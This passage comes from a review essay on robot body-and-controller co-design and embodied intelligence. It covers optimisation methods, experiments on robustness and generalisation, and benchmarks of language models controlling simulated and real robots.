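The best force is 2m. With that force the reward is 4m, so longer shins are better. Now suppose m is 1 but the controller has only reached c = 1. If c stays fixed, the slope of the reward with respect to m is 4 + 4(c − 2m), which is 0, so there seems to be nothing to gain from longer shins. The full slope also includes the controller's response:

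dR/dm = ∂R/∂m + (dc*/dm)(∂R/∂c)

The best force rises by 2 for each extra unit of length, so dc*/dm is 2. The slope with respect to c is −2(c − 2m), which is also 2. The total is 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, the correct answer. If the controller had already reached c = 2, the first term would be 4 and the second would be 0. The correction therefore matters when the controller has not yet adapted to the body, as is usual in joint training.

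A robot either has a leg or does not, so adding one has no gradient. Dai and colleagues therefore work with the probabilities of edits to the body, and use sampled episodes to estimate how changing those probabilities would affect the controller's learning. Calculating the controller's response also involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is unstable, so they replace the matrix with a more stable approximation. In a stair-climbing task, the approximation led to a reward of about 6,000, compared with 2,500 for the direct calculation.

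The team changed BodyGen only by adding the correction, so the comparison with BodyGen isolates the correction's effect. Across seven runs per task, they report an average improvement of 20.66 per cent over the strongest competing method. On the harder three-dimensional tasks, such as climbing stairs and pushing a box, the improvement was 32.02 per cent.

The method needs some damping to keep the correction from becoming erratic. Performance fell when Dai and colleagues removed the damping or made it so strong that the correction disappeared. Three edits per body were too few to produce good designs, while eleven made the search harder. They tested only simulated robots and describe transfer to physical ones as an open problem.

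### A shared code for body and controller

In BodyGen and its Stackelberg version, body design and control influence each other mainly through the reward. *Bridging Body and Brain* adds a more direct connection with GeCode, a method that describes a type of body with a short list of numbers, by analogy with genes, and feeds that list to both the design network and the control network. A single change to the list can then alter both the proposed body and how the controller moves it.

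GeCode first learns to encode bodies as numbers by compressing and reconstructing many random ones, so that similar bodies get similar codes. The search then begins with a few random codes. In each episode, the design network receives one of these codes and earns a bonus for building a body close to it. After each round, every code moves towards the best body found near it and the best body found anywhere. GeCode drops codes that the design network cannot reliably turn into bodies, until only one is left.

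Across twelve tasks with five runs each, GeCode's final rewards were on average about 69 per cent higher than those of Stackelberg PPO, the method of Dai and colleagues. GeCode needed 48.4 per cent less computing time to match Stackelberg PPO's best performance. Dai helped with the experiments, so the comparison is less likely to be unfair to Stackelberg PPO. Removing the code from either network lowered performance, so giving it to both seems to help.

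Starting with one code covered too little of the design space, while starting with ten slowed the early stages of the search. Because only one code survives, the search still ends in a single region, and its success depends on reaching a good region before the other codes are eliminated.

### Gradients through the simulator

The methods so far learn about a body by running it and looking at the reward. A differentiable simulator can also calculate how the result would change if the body were slightly different. At each step it computes the next state from the present state sₜ, the motor command aₜ and the body m:

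sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, m)

Let L be the quantity to minimise, such as the distance between the robot's final position and a target. Wang and colleagues apply the chain rule, starting from the last step and working backwards:

∂L/∂sₜ = (∂L/∂sₜ₊₁)(∂F/∂sₜ)

The body affects every step, so for a fixed series of motor commands its total effect is

dL/dm = Σₜ (∂L/∂sₜ₊₁)(∂F/∂m)

For example, suppose a robot with leg length m keeps 90 per cent of its speed sₜ at each step and gains m times its push aₜ, so that sₜ₊₁ = 0.9sₜ + m·aₜ. It starts from rest and makes two pushes of size 1. The first push brings its speed to m. At the next step 0.9m of that remains, and the second push adds another m. The final speed is 1.9m, so each extra unit of leg length adds 1.9. Lengthening the legs from 2 to 2.1 would raise the final speed from 3.8 to 3.99.

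One run gives the slope for every measurement of the body, whereas a search by mutation needs a separate trial for each change. The same calculation can also update the controller.

Gradient-based search works only for changes that have a slope, so it cannot add or remove a leg unless the designer finds a gradual way to represent the change. Long runs are also a problem. An early effect that grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and the resulting slope is a poor guide for any change that is not tiny.

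David Matthews, Bongard and colleagues used gradients to design robot bodies in *Efficient Automatic Design of Robots* (2023). Mertan and Cheney say that this makes it easier to find a path from one body to a better one, but that researchers still need to compare it with other methods and test it on more complex problems. *Bridging Body and Brain* lists the work among methods that fit a body to a fixed controller. Such methods avoid retraining, but the resulting body may work poorly with any other controller.

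### Controllers that carry over to new bodies

A search could also score a new body immediately if it had a controller that already worked on many bodies. The child in the opening example might then start near 13 instead of 6. In *Accelerated Co-Design of Robots through Morphological Pretraining*, Luke Strgar and Sam Kriegman train one controller on many bodies and then use it to score new designs, so each design no longer needs its own training run.

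The scores then depend on which bodies the controller has practised with. A promising design that differs from all of them may score badly, which brings back the original problem. In *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared controllers favour bodies that had a head start. They cite Mertan and Cheney, but those experiments passed a controller from one parent to one child, so they don't show how well a controller trained in advance on many bodies would handle a new one.

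Inheritance from a single parent can also work better if the controller is designed for it. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it no longer fits the body when a mutation adds a muscle cell. In *Evolving Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat the robot as a graph of connected points. The network applies the same rule at every point and combines the results before sending commands to the muscles. When the body mutates, the child keeps the shared layers and the settings for its surviving muscles. The settings for new muscles start at random, and the whole network then continues training.

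In four Evolution Gym tasks with three runs each, the graph network generally matched or beat ordinary networks. In one comparison on a box-throwing task, the two graph versions scored 6.08 and 6.26. An ordinary network scored 3.27 with inheritance and 3.35 without it, so inheritance did not improve the ordinary network's score on this task.

Wang and colleagues also describe their results as near-optimal on Catcher, one of the tasks at which the original Evolution Gym methods had failed, though the improvement was mainly in consistency. All the methods they tested produced broadly similar bodies, which suggests that the new network improved control more than it improved the search for bodies.

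### Learning curves as a signal about the body

Training every body from scratch removes the inherited mismatch, but a search can still misjudge a body if it stops training too soon. Song and colleagues describe a robot's learning curve as

f(C) = A·tanh(α·C/C*)

Here C is the number of training iterations, C* is the number needed for full training (3,000 in the experiments), A is the highest score the robot approaches, and α sets how quickly it does so. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.

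Suppose one robot has A = 6 and α = 4, and another has A = 10 and α = 1.5. After 1,000 iterations, a common stopping point, the first scores 5.2 and the second 4.6. After 3,000, the first has improved only to 6.0, while the second has reached 9.1. A search that stops at 1,000 iterations therefore keeps the first robot, even though the second would score higher with more iterations.

Among 250 of the best soft robots from a box-carrying task, the correlation between learning speed (α) and performance limit (A) was only 0.05. Shorter training led the search to keep more of the fast learners, even when slower ones had higher limits.

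Song and colleagues think this also explains the morphological Baldwin effect in unimals. The unimals' learning curves were still rising when training stopped, so fast learners had an advantage even though tournaments counted only the final score. In the soft-robot experiments, the average learning speed rose over the generations when training was short but stayed level when training ran for 3,000 iterations. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it on unimals.

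One remedy, AdaControl, trains every robot in a generation for 500 iterations and provisionally picks the survivors. While the survivors are learning more than 1.1 times as fast as the population average, it keeps training all the robots for another 100 iterations and picking again, up to 2,000 iterations. In three Evolution Gym tasks, it averaged between 584 and 1,064 iterations per body. That was 65 to 81 per cent less than full training, and the best robots performed about as well.

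However, early curves give limited information. When x is small, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the curve is nearly the straight line A·α·C/C*, and many combinations of A and α give the same slope. AdaControl has to estimate learning speed from these incomplete curves. The threshold of 1.1 is also a compromise, because stricter values reduced the variety of good robots in two of the three tasks.

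### Bodies proposed by generative models

The remaining approach replaces random mutations with a generative model that proposes new bodies resembling high-scoring ones. In MorphVAE, a neural network learns to compress good bodies into a few numbers, then turns new combinations of those numbers into bodies. MorphVAE retrains this network after every round of selection. LASeR gives a language model examples of earlier bodies and asks it for more. The examples change from round to round, but the language model needs no further training.

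Song and colleagues regard MorphVAE and LASeR as leading methods for designing soft robots, but found that a simple genetic algorithm with AdaControl performed about as well and produced a wider variety of good bodies. Several members of the team had also built MorphVAE, so they had little reason to make it look weak. MorphVAE and LASeR trained each body for 1,000 iterations. The resulting scores favour bodies that learn quickly, so a generator that learns from them can end up proposing more bodies of that kind.

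### What co-design costs compared with training a controller

For a fixed body, engineers train only one controller. An Evolution Gym search trains up to 750, and a DERL run trains about 4,000. AdaControl reduces the training per body, but its searches still tried 1,000 bodies and used between 584,000 and 1.06 million training iterations. Fully training a controller for one fixed body takes 3,000 iterations, so co-design needed roughly 195 to 355 times as much training.

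Inheriting controllers seems to greatly reduce the computation needed for each joint search, but the search usually has to be repeated to find a near-optimal body. Mertan and Cheney spent half of each joint search on body changes and half on controller changes, so a run takes about twice as much computation as one that evolves only the controller. Only 13 to 22 per cent of runs found a near-optimal body, so an engineer would need about five to eight runs on average to find one. Those runs would take about 9 to 15 times the computation of a single controller-only run, in a design space far smaller than that of most robots.

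Whether joint search is worthwhile depends partly on how badly the original body fits the task. In *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They compared a search over the controller alone with one that could also change the lengths of the arm's two segments. In one example, the joint search levelled off at an error score of about 0.02 after 20 to 30 generations, while the controller-only search took about 100 generations to reach its plateau of about 0.03.

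Across many targets, changing the arm helped most near obstacles and at the edge of its reach. In open space the two methods did about equally well, and in a few corners the original arm was better. This is a favourable case for co-design, because the body added only two parameters to the controller's roughly 1,400. A search that can add limbs or rearrange materials has far more possibilities to test.

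Co-design may also improve the controller. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies from their map, whose best controllers had all come from joint searches, and evolved new controllers for them while keeping the bodies fixed. For two of the five, none of the ten new runs per body came close to the original score. Mertan and Cheney suspect that practice on a series of different bodies had kept the original controllers from settling into a poor way of moving.

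The evidence for this is preliminary. The five controllers were the best results from 300 joint runs, so some may have been lucky. Each joint run also used twice the computation of a controller-only run. Mertan and Cheney acknowledge this imbalance and say that more computation might let the controller-only runs catch up.

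## Whether body design helps an agent generalise

Co-design takes far more computation than training one controller, so the resulting body ought to be useful for more than one task. Bongard (2010) argued that embodied AI would gain credibility in robotics and cognitive science only if researchers showed why bodies and controllers should evolve together, as well as how. One possible reason is that a good body helps an agent generalise, but researchers use "generalise" to refer to at least four abilities.

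- Faster learning: given more training, it learns to climb stairs sooner than a robot with a different body.
- Robustness: it stays on its feet when somebody pushes it or the grass gives way to gravel, with no further training. Bongard and Lipson (2014), in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, keep the word "resilience" for a machine that drops a failed behaviour and finds a new one, for example after damage.
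- Retention: it learns to climb stairs without getting worse at crossing the field.
- Transfer between bodies: its controller also works in a robot with longer legs, or with six of them.

Gupta and colleagues tested only whether learning was faster in the eight-task unimal experiment. Transfer between bodies is a property of the controller. It supports a rival explanation, that agents generalise because their controllers had varied training, and that the design of any one body contributes little.

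### Robots that began without legs

The best-known result on robustness is from Bongard's *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior* (2011). He evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to reach a light 20 metres away. In the first phase, a robot began each attempt with a snake-like body and grew legs as it moved, so that it stood upright only at the end. Once a controller reached the light, the legs grew faster. They were complete two-thirds of the way through the attempt in the second phase, one-third of the way through in the third, and from the start in the last. Bongard set this schedule himself, and evolution changed only the controllers.

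He compared these robots with four other groups, all of which finished with the same upright body:

- Robots that had full, upright legs in every phase.
- Robots whose legs lay flat in the first phase and stood 30 degrees steeper in each later one, but did not move to a new stance during an attempt.
- Robots that had legs from the start and raised them from flat to upright during each attempt, sooner in each phase.
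- Robots that were legless in the first phase and had longer, steeper legs in each later one, but did not grow during an attempt.

Bongard did this with a four-legged and a six-legged robot, placing the light straight ahead or at one of four angles up to 45 degrees to the left. He ran each combination 100 times, for 5,000 runs in total. Each run started with 400 random controllers and ended when an upright robot reached the light or after 30 hours of computing time.

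Six-legged robots that grew legs found a successful controller significantly sooner than those that always had legs, wherever the light was. Four-legged robots that grew legs did so only in the hardest case, with the light 45 degrees to the side. Growing legs also beat raising them for the six-legged robot at all five light angles (p ≤ 0.00087 for each), but for the four-legged robot the difference was not significant.

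The robots whose legs lengthened only between phases took longer to succeed than the robots that always had legs, so changing the body was not enough by itself. Bongard explains that each time the legs lengthened, the controllers suddenly received unfamiliar sensor signals and had to evolve the skill again. A controller in a growing robot had already controlled every stage between snake and walker. It had also started with an easier problem, because a snake-like body cannot fall over.

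To test robustness, Bongard reran each final controller 100 times in the upright robot while applying small random pushes. Controllers that had evolved in bodies that grew legs lost less of their performance than those evolved in bodies that always had them. He suspects this is because they had coped with many different relationships between motor commands and sensor readings. The more robust controllers also relied more on the spine for propulsion, which suggests that the legs had specialised in balance, though he says this needs closer study. In *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals*, a magazine account of the experiment, MacIver finds the cause of the faster evolution fairly clear and the cause of the robustness less so.

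All the robots had the same kind of body when Bongard pushed them. Within each type, their networks were also the same size, with 270 adjustable numbers for the four-legged robot and 624 for the six-legged one. The difference in robustness must therefore come from the values of those numbers, which evolution had set while the robots practised in different bodies. So the experiment shows that varied training helps, and the changing body provided the variety. It does not show that one body is more robust than another, although the result is often cited as evidence for the importance of bodies.

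A group of robots with fixed legs, trained with random pushes or on uneven ground, would have been a useful comparison. Bongard points out that such methods usually need more evaluations, because each controller has to perform in several settings, whereas his growing robots became more robust with fewer. He did not compare the two approaches directly.

### Bodies that tolerate a changing controller

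In *How morphological development can guide evolution*, Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard write that they knew of only four earlier cases in which a simulated robot's body changed while it was behaving. In their own soft robots, evolution found bodies that the published version describes as robust to changes in control.

Suppose two bodies both score 10, but a small change in muscle timing reduces one score to 9 and the other to 3. A search can try many new controllers on the first body without losing most of its gains, but it can hardly alter the second body's controller. Tolerance to changes in the controller belongs under faster learning, because it makes better controllers easier to find, and it is a different property from staying upright after a push.

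The evidence on whether letting bodies change helps evolution is mixed. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* contrasts two similar studies by Kriegman and colleagues. In the first, soft robots changed their stiffness in response to the environment and evolution did not improve, but it did improve in the second. Bongard's leg-lengthening group got slower, so the benefit seems to depend on how and when the body changes.

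### Harder environments and more complex bodies

Gupta and colleagues found that bodies evolved in harder environments were easier to train on new tasks. One possible reason is that hard environments produce more complex bodies. *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* (Auerbach and Bongard, 2014) tested whether they do, using robots whose three-dimensional shape could evolve freely. Some robots had to cross flat ground with good grip, while others had to cross slippery blocks, where they moved by reaching into the gaps and pushing or pulling.

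The measure of complexity was how much the curvature varies over a robot's surface, so a smooth ball scores low and a body with knobs and hollows scores high. Bongard and Lipson recount that the two groups did not differ significantly at first. When Auerbach and Bongard added a penalty for complexity, more complex bodies evolved on the blocks than on flat ground. Not every harder environment produced more complex bodies than the simple one it was paired with, but none produced simpler bodies.

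The penalty on complexity probably matters because evolution in this system adds complexity by itself. Complexity rose even when Auerbach and Bongard let robots survive at random, though more slowly than under selection for movement. Without the penalty, both groups can accumulate knobs and hollows, but a penalised robot tends to keep only those that help it move.

*Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots* repeats the objection that the measure does not capture recognisable traits such as the number of limbs. In *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, Miras, Ferrante and colleagues (2020) used a wider set of measures for bodies, controllers and behaviour, and found that changing the environment altered these traits to different degrees.

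Neither study measured whether the more complex bodies learned new tasks faster, withstood pushes better or kept old skills. A complex body could just as well be harder to control. The link between environment and complexity therefore gives little support to the unimal result, which has more direct evidence from learning on new tasks.

### Learning to reach a light in several places

A neural network that improves at one task often gets worse at another, because both tasks depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the network learns the tasks one after the other, and catastrophic interference when it learns them together. Bongard's doctoral student Joshua Powers studied whether an agent's body affects this problem.

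One experiment in his thesis, *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control*, compared three simulated robots that had to reach a light nine units away: one with legs, one with wheels, and one with wheels at the ends of movable legs. Each had eight motors and a network with 40 adjustable parameters. The light could be in either of two places, and each robot had to use the same network for both.

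Powers also varied how the program combined a robot's two scores. Each score was 1/d², where d is the robot's final distance from the light. Suppose a specialist finishes 1 unit from the light in the first place and 9 units from it in the second, while a generalist finishes 2 units away both times. The specialist wins by about 1.01 to 0.50 if the program adds the scores, but the generalist wins by 0.25 to about 0.01 if the program counts only the worse score.

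The table gives the average final distance from the light in each robot's worse environment, over 30 runs. Lower numbers are better.

| Scoring rule | Legs | Wheels | Wheels on legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 8.18 | 8.39 | 5.92 |
| Product of the two scores | 6.53 | 3.59 | 1.23 |
| Worse score only | 5.83 | 3.58 | 1.30 |

Starting from the legged robot with added scores, changing only the body reduced the distance by about 2.3 units, from 8.18 to 5.92. Changing only the scoring rule reduced it by about 2.4. Changing both reduced it by 6.9, much more than the two separate gains combined. In this experiment, most of the body's benefit therefore appeared only when the training rewarded all-round performance. With four possible places for the light, the robot with wheels on legs again did better than the others but could not reach the light in all four.

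Powers, Grindle and colleagues (2021), in *A good body is all you need*, went on to a robot simple enough to test almost exhaustively. It is a square with two wheels and two light sensors, and its controller has just two adjustable numbers, w₁ and w₂. If s₁ and s₂ are the sensor readings, then

turning rate = w₁s₁ − w₂s₂

speed = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)/2

The team tried 6,561 placements of the sensors with 14,641 settings of the controller each, or about 96 million robots. Each robot had to reach a light from four starting places. For every placement, the team calculated two fractions:

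learnability = settings that succeed from all four places / all settings

resistance to interference = settings that succeed from all four places / settings that succeed from at least one

A standard design with symmetrically placed sensors had a learnability of 0.0018, meaning that about 26 of the 14,641 settings worked from all four places. The best design, with asymmetrically placed sensors, scored 0.1206, or about 1,766 settings. Resistance was 0.014 in the standard design, so a setting that worked from one place would almost certainly fail from another. It rose to 0.648 in the best design, where such a setting would probably work from all four.

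The team also trained every design with four search methods, and designs with higher fractions needed significantly fewer attempts. They then let a single search adjust the sensors and the controller together. This joint search reliably beat a search over only the controller of the standard design, which never succeeded from all four starting places within its allotted attempts. As the joint search went on, the sensor readings from the four places became more alike. Powers and colleagues suggest that this is how the body helps, since a controller that receives similar signals everywhere does not need a separate response for each place.

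Only part of this concerns retention. The robots trained in all the environments at once, so they were never taught one skill, then a second, and then retested on the first. The controllers were also tiny and had no memory. Powers and colleagues note that when both sensors are in the same spot, the robot cannot tell the environments apart without memory, such as a recurrent network provides. A larger controller might therefore do well with sensor placements that scored badly here. The sensor experiment shows that layout can matter a great deal to a simple controller, but not how much of the advantage remains in a controller with millions of parameters.

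### One controller for a thousand robots

The rival explanation is that a controller becomes versatile by training in many situations, whether or not its body has been optimised. An early example is MetaMorph, a 2022 system from members of the unimal team. It used a single transformer, which was trained to control 100 unimals and could then control others it had not trained on.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tests how this ability grows with the number of training bodies. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots (348 humanoids, 332 four-legged and 332 six-legged) by varying the size of their parts, the number of knees in each leg and the range of the joints. They first used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller for each robot. They then trained a single network to imitate these controllers, with a description of each robot's joints among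 its inputs. They kept a fifth of the robots out of this training for testing.

Within one class of robot, training on all the available bodies instead of 5 per cent of them could double the reward on unfamiliar robots. Four-legged and six-legged robots stopped improving after about 100 training bodies, but humanoids kept improving, perhaps because they are less stable. Combining all three classes in training raised the average reward on unfamiliar robots from 18 to nearly 30.

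Each body contributed the same number of recorded movements, so adding bodies also added data. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept only 5 per cent of the bodies and recorded more movements from each. Once the network had four times as much data, further recordings brought almost no benefit. The variety of bodies therefore helped in a way that extra data from the same few bodies did not.

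The network also controlled two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1, with no further training. It did less well on the H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees, the network kept the robot walking with a limp. All the training in simulation took place on flat ground, so the scores measure transfer between bodies and not robustness to terrain, although the real Go2 did manage grass, gravel and cobblestones. The test robots also came from the same generator as the training robots.

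The result partly supports both sides. It shows that a controller can work in many bodies that nobody designed to make control easy, which fits the rival explanation. But the controller benefited from training in varied bodies, as in Bongard's experiment with growing legs.

### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large network that learns from many recorded tasks and takes camera images and written instructions as input. Its builders usually work with arms of fixed design and try to transfer skills between them through training. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these models on arms that were new to the models.

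Their own model, OmniAct, learned from about a million simulated movements by some 800,000 computer-generated arms. Besides images and instructions, it receives the position and direction of every joint as seen from each camera. In 2,000 tests with unfamiliar arms in unfamiliar rooms, it completed 63.0 per cent of the tasks, such as picking up an object or opening something. The foundation model π0.5 completed 17.8 per cent and MolmoAct2 14.7 per cent, in versions trained for one particular arm. On a smaller set of tasks, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra completed 41.1 per cent and OmniAct 64.7 per cent.

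The most informative comparison is with a version of UMI, an older method, that Fan and colleagues trained on the same movements but without the description of the joints. This version completed 57.9 per cent, so most of OmniAct's lead over π0.5 does not depend on that description. That part of the lead may come from the variety of arms in training, but π0.5 also differs in size, design and data, and its training included real recordings.

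Fan and colleagues also trained OmniAct on fewer arms, with the same network and training schedule. Halving the number of arms lowered its success rate by 6.5 percentage points, and cutting the number to an eighth lowered the rate by 26.8. However, they collected only about 1.3 successful movements per arm, so removing arms presumably removed nearly the same share of the data. They did not check, as the locomotion study did, whether more data from the same bodies would have done as well.

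The joint description made more difference on real arms. With a Franka arm, OmniAct succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and the UMI version in 11. With OpenYAM, a small arm unlike most of those in the training data, OmniAct succeeded in 13 and the UMI version in none. A version of MolmoAct2 trained for OpenYAM succeeded in 7. Twenty attempts per arm is a small sample, but a gap of 13 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

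The body still mattered. OmniAct picked up an object from above with OpenYAM, but approached the same distant spot from the side with Lite6, an arm with a short reach. The way Fan and colleagues generated their training arms also suggests that design matters. Of the arms the computer generated, 84.4 per cent failed because their parts collided with one another, and 97.5 per cent of the rest could not reach typical grasping positions, which left about 0.4 per cent of the original set.

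Extra joints helped an arm to pass, with pass rates of 0.016 per cent for six joints, 0.299 per cent for seven and 0.653 per cent for eight. Among the arms that passed, the planning program completed a task 35 or 36 per cent of the time, whatever the number of joints. The higher pass rates fit Hoffmann's view that spare joints make a body versatile, though randomly generated arms are much worse than anything an engineer would build. The results also mean that OmniAct's success rates apply only to arms that can do the job at all. A controller can be trained to work in many reasonable bodies, but not to reach further than an arm's joints allow.

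### What a fair test would hold constant

To measure how much a body contributes to generalisation, researchers would have to compare two bodies while keeping three things equal. The controllers should be the same size, since a small network may depend more on the body than a large one. They should be trained on the same variety of terrain, tasks and disturbances. Each pairing of body and controller should also use the same total computation, including the computation used to search for the body. The table shows how far the main comparisons meet these conditions.

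| What the researchers compared | Controller size | Computation | Variety of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that grew legs and robots that always had them (Bongard) | Same | Each run stopped at success or after 30 hours | Different, since growing robots practised in many bodies |
| Legs, wheels and wheels on legs (*Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control*) | Same | Same number of generations | Same |
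| Adjustable and fixed sensors (Powers and colleagues) | Same | Search for the sensor layout included | Same four starting places |
| Unimals from three environments (Gupta and colleagues) | Same type of network | Same training, after similar amounts of evolution | Same tasks |
| More bodies and more data from a few bodies (*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*) | Same | Extra data in both cases | Different, as intended |
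| All the simulated arms and an eighth of them (Fan and colleagues) | Same | Same training schedule | Fewer arms, and probably fewer movements |

Powers's experiments come closest to answering this question, and the body made a large difference in them. But they use only one kind of task and very small networks, and they test robots in the same situations they trained in. The unimal comparison uses much larger networks and new tasks, but it compares evolved bodies only with other evolved bodies, so it doesn't show whether the computation used for evolution would have been better used for training.

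These studies cannot settle whether a better body or broader training achieves robustness with less computation, because none of them compares the two fairly. A fair comparison would give an evolved unimal and an ordinary four-legged body the same total of 20 billion simulation steps, the number used in a DERL run. The ordinary body's single controller would spend all of them training on hills, rubble and random pushes. The unimal's controller would be the same size and train on the same mixture, but only for the steps left after evolving the body. Both would then be tested on a new slope without further training.

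Broad training can also take a lot of computation. Training the separate controllers for the thousand walking robots took more than 2 trillion steps, the same number as 100 DERL runs, before the shared network's training began.

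## Whether capable AI needs a body at all

The robots in those studies all had bodies, simulated or real, so the studies don't test Pfeifer and Bongard's claim that programs without a body are not intelligent. Part of that claim follows from their definition of intelligence, and no experiment can refute that part. But experiments can test their prediction that some abilities develop only in an agent that acts on the physical world and sees what happens.

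### Learning by pushing

In 2023, Bongard said that embodied intelligence "has to push against the world and observe the world pushing back". Jordan News' *Can intelligence be separated from the body?*, which quotes him, also quotes Boyuan Chen, a roboticist at Duke University, who believes that intelligence "can't be born without having the perspective of physical embodiments". Bongard told Farsight, more modestly, that AI can't understand cause and effect "very well" without a body.

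One argument that capable AI needs a body concerns meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer come to mean anything, a puzzle he named the symbol grounding problem. His answer, as Chalmers (2024) describes it in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, was that symbols need a causal connection to the environment through the senses. A program that has read about water but never sensed it can link the word only to other words, such as "wet", "river" and "drink".

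The other argument is that acting on things helps show what causes what. Suppose storms come on one day in five, and a barometer's needle drops before every storm and at no other time. Someone who only keeps records will find that a storm always follows a low needle, and might conclude that the needle causes the storm. If they push the needle down on random days, they will find that storms still come on only one day in five. A few pushes can therefore rule out an explanation that any number of records would leave open. A baby gets this kind of evidence by dropping a spoon, as did the robot that told a block from a table by knocking into it.

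If this is right, a system trained mainly on text, images and code should do badly when it has to find out how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

An AI system can do very advanced reasoning without a body. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, the best AI score was about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. But mathematics is an easy case for a system without a body, because a proof does not depend on how anything in the world behaves.

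ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the prediction. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to try things out and infer both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives two scores for the model:

- 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
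- 99.9 per cent with a set-up that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software around the model. The software clearly matters, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But which score is fairer makes little difference to the question of bodies, because the two set-ups handle the model's memory differently and neither gives the model a body.

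In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model had reached 100 per cent. The improvement is large if the model used the first set-up but tiny if it used the second.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. So it learned how its actions changed an unfamiliar environment, and it needed few trials to do so. Its earlier training involved far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so this is not evidence that it learns from little experience overall. (An adult player also brings decades of practice to the game.)

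The games are much tidier than a kitchen. They wait for the player to move, and nothing in them slips, bends or spills.

### Dishes and laundry

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

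The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and, with partial credit, scored 71.0 out of 100. It always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models could walk the robot around packages to a goal, though a separate controller kept it balanced. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

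The models had the most trouble with grasping. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In an extra task, seven models broke a dish at least once after a warning that it was fragile.

Robots' Last Exam, a test released three days later, shows how much of the difficulty comes from working through a body. Nine models attempted 16 full jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and other workplaces. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that when the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When they had to use a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot with the limits of a real body, none of the nine completed any.

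Scoring a system on complete jobs is a harsh test because one mistake can spoil every later step. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate tasks, about 57 per cent, when each began from a prepared state. At that rate, it would finish a chain of five independent steps only 6 per cent of the time.

Physical common sense is also weak. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on six everyday situations, first in written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded well to the descriptions, but often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot.

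These failures fit the view that handling objects has to be learned through a body, but there are other explanations. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median of 4 minutes, so some of its earlier failures came from the connection between model and robot.

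If capable AI depended on practice with a body, models trained specifically on robot data should also be well ahead, but the evidence is mixed. OmniAct, which learned from simulated arm movements, beat GPT-6 Astra. However, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every dedicated robot controller in its index. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot software, also reports that the best system on five benchmarks reliably completes only 43 per cent of the tasks (at least 80 per cent of the time), up from 25 per cent three months earlier.

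Brooks seems to have been right that movement is harder than reasoning. But machines did not have to learn movement first, since language models could do research-level mathematics before they could load a washing machine.

### Second-hand experience

Language models may be able to learn about causes without a body because they learn from what people have done with theirs. People have tampered with barometers, burned their fingers and dropped eggs, and written about what happened. A model trained on these accounts gets the results of experiments as well as passive records. In *Glamour muscles*, a 2023 essay on what embodiment means, Beaulieu and Kriegman accept that a machine might learn causes faster by choosing its own actions, but say that a program without a body needs only a large enough set of relevant observations to learn the same thing.

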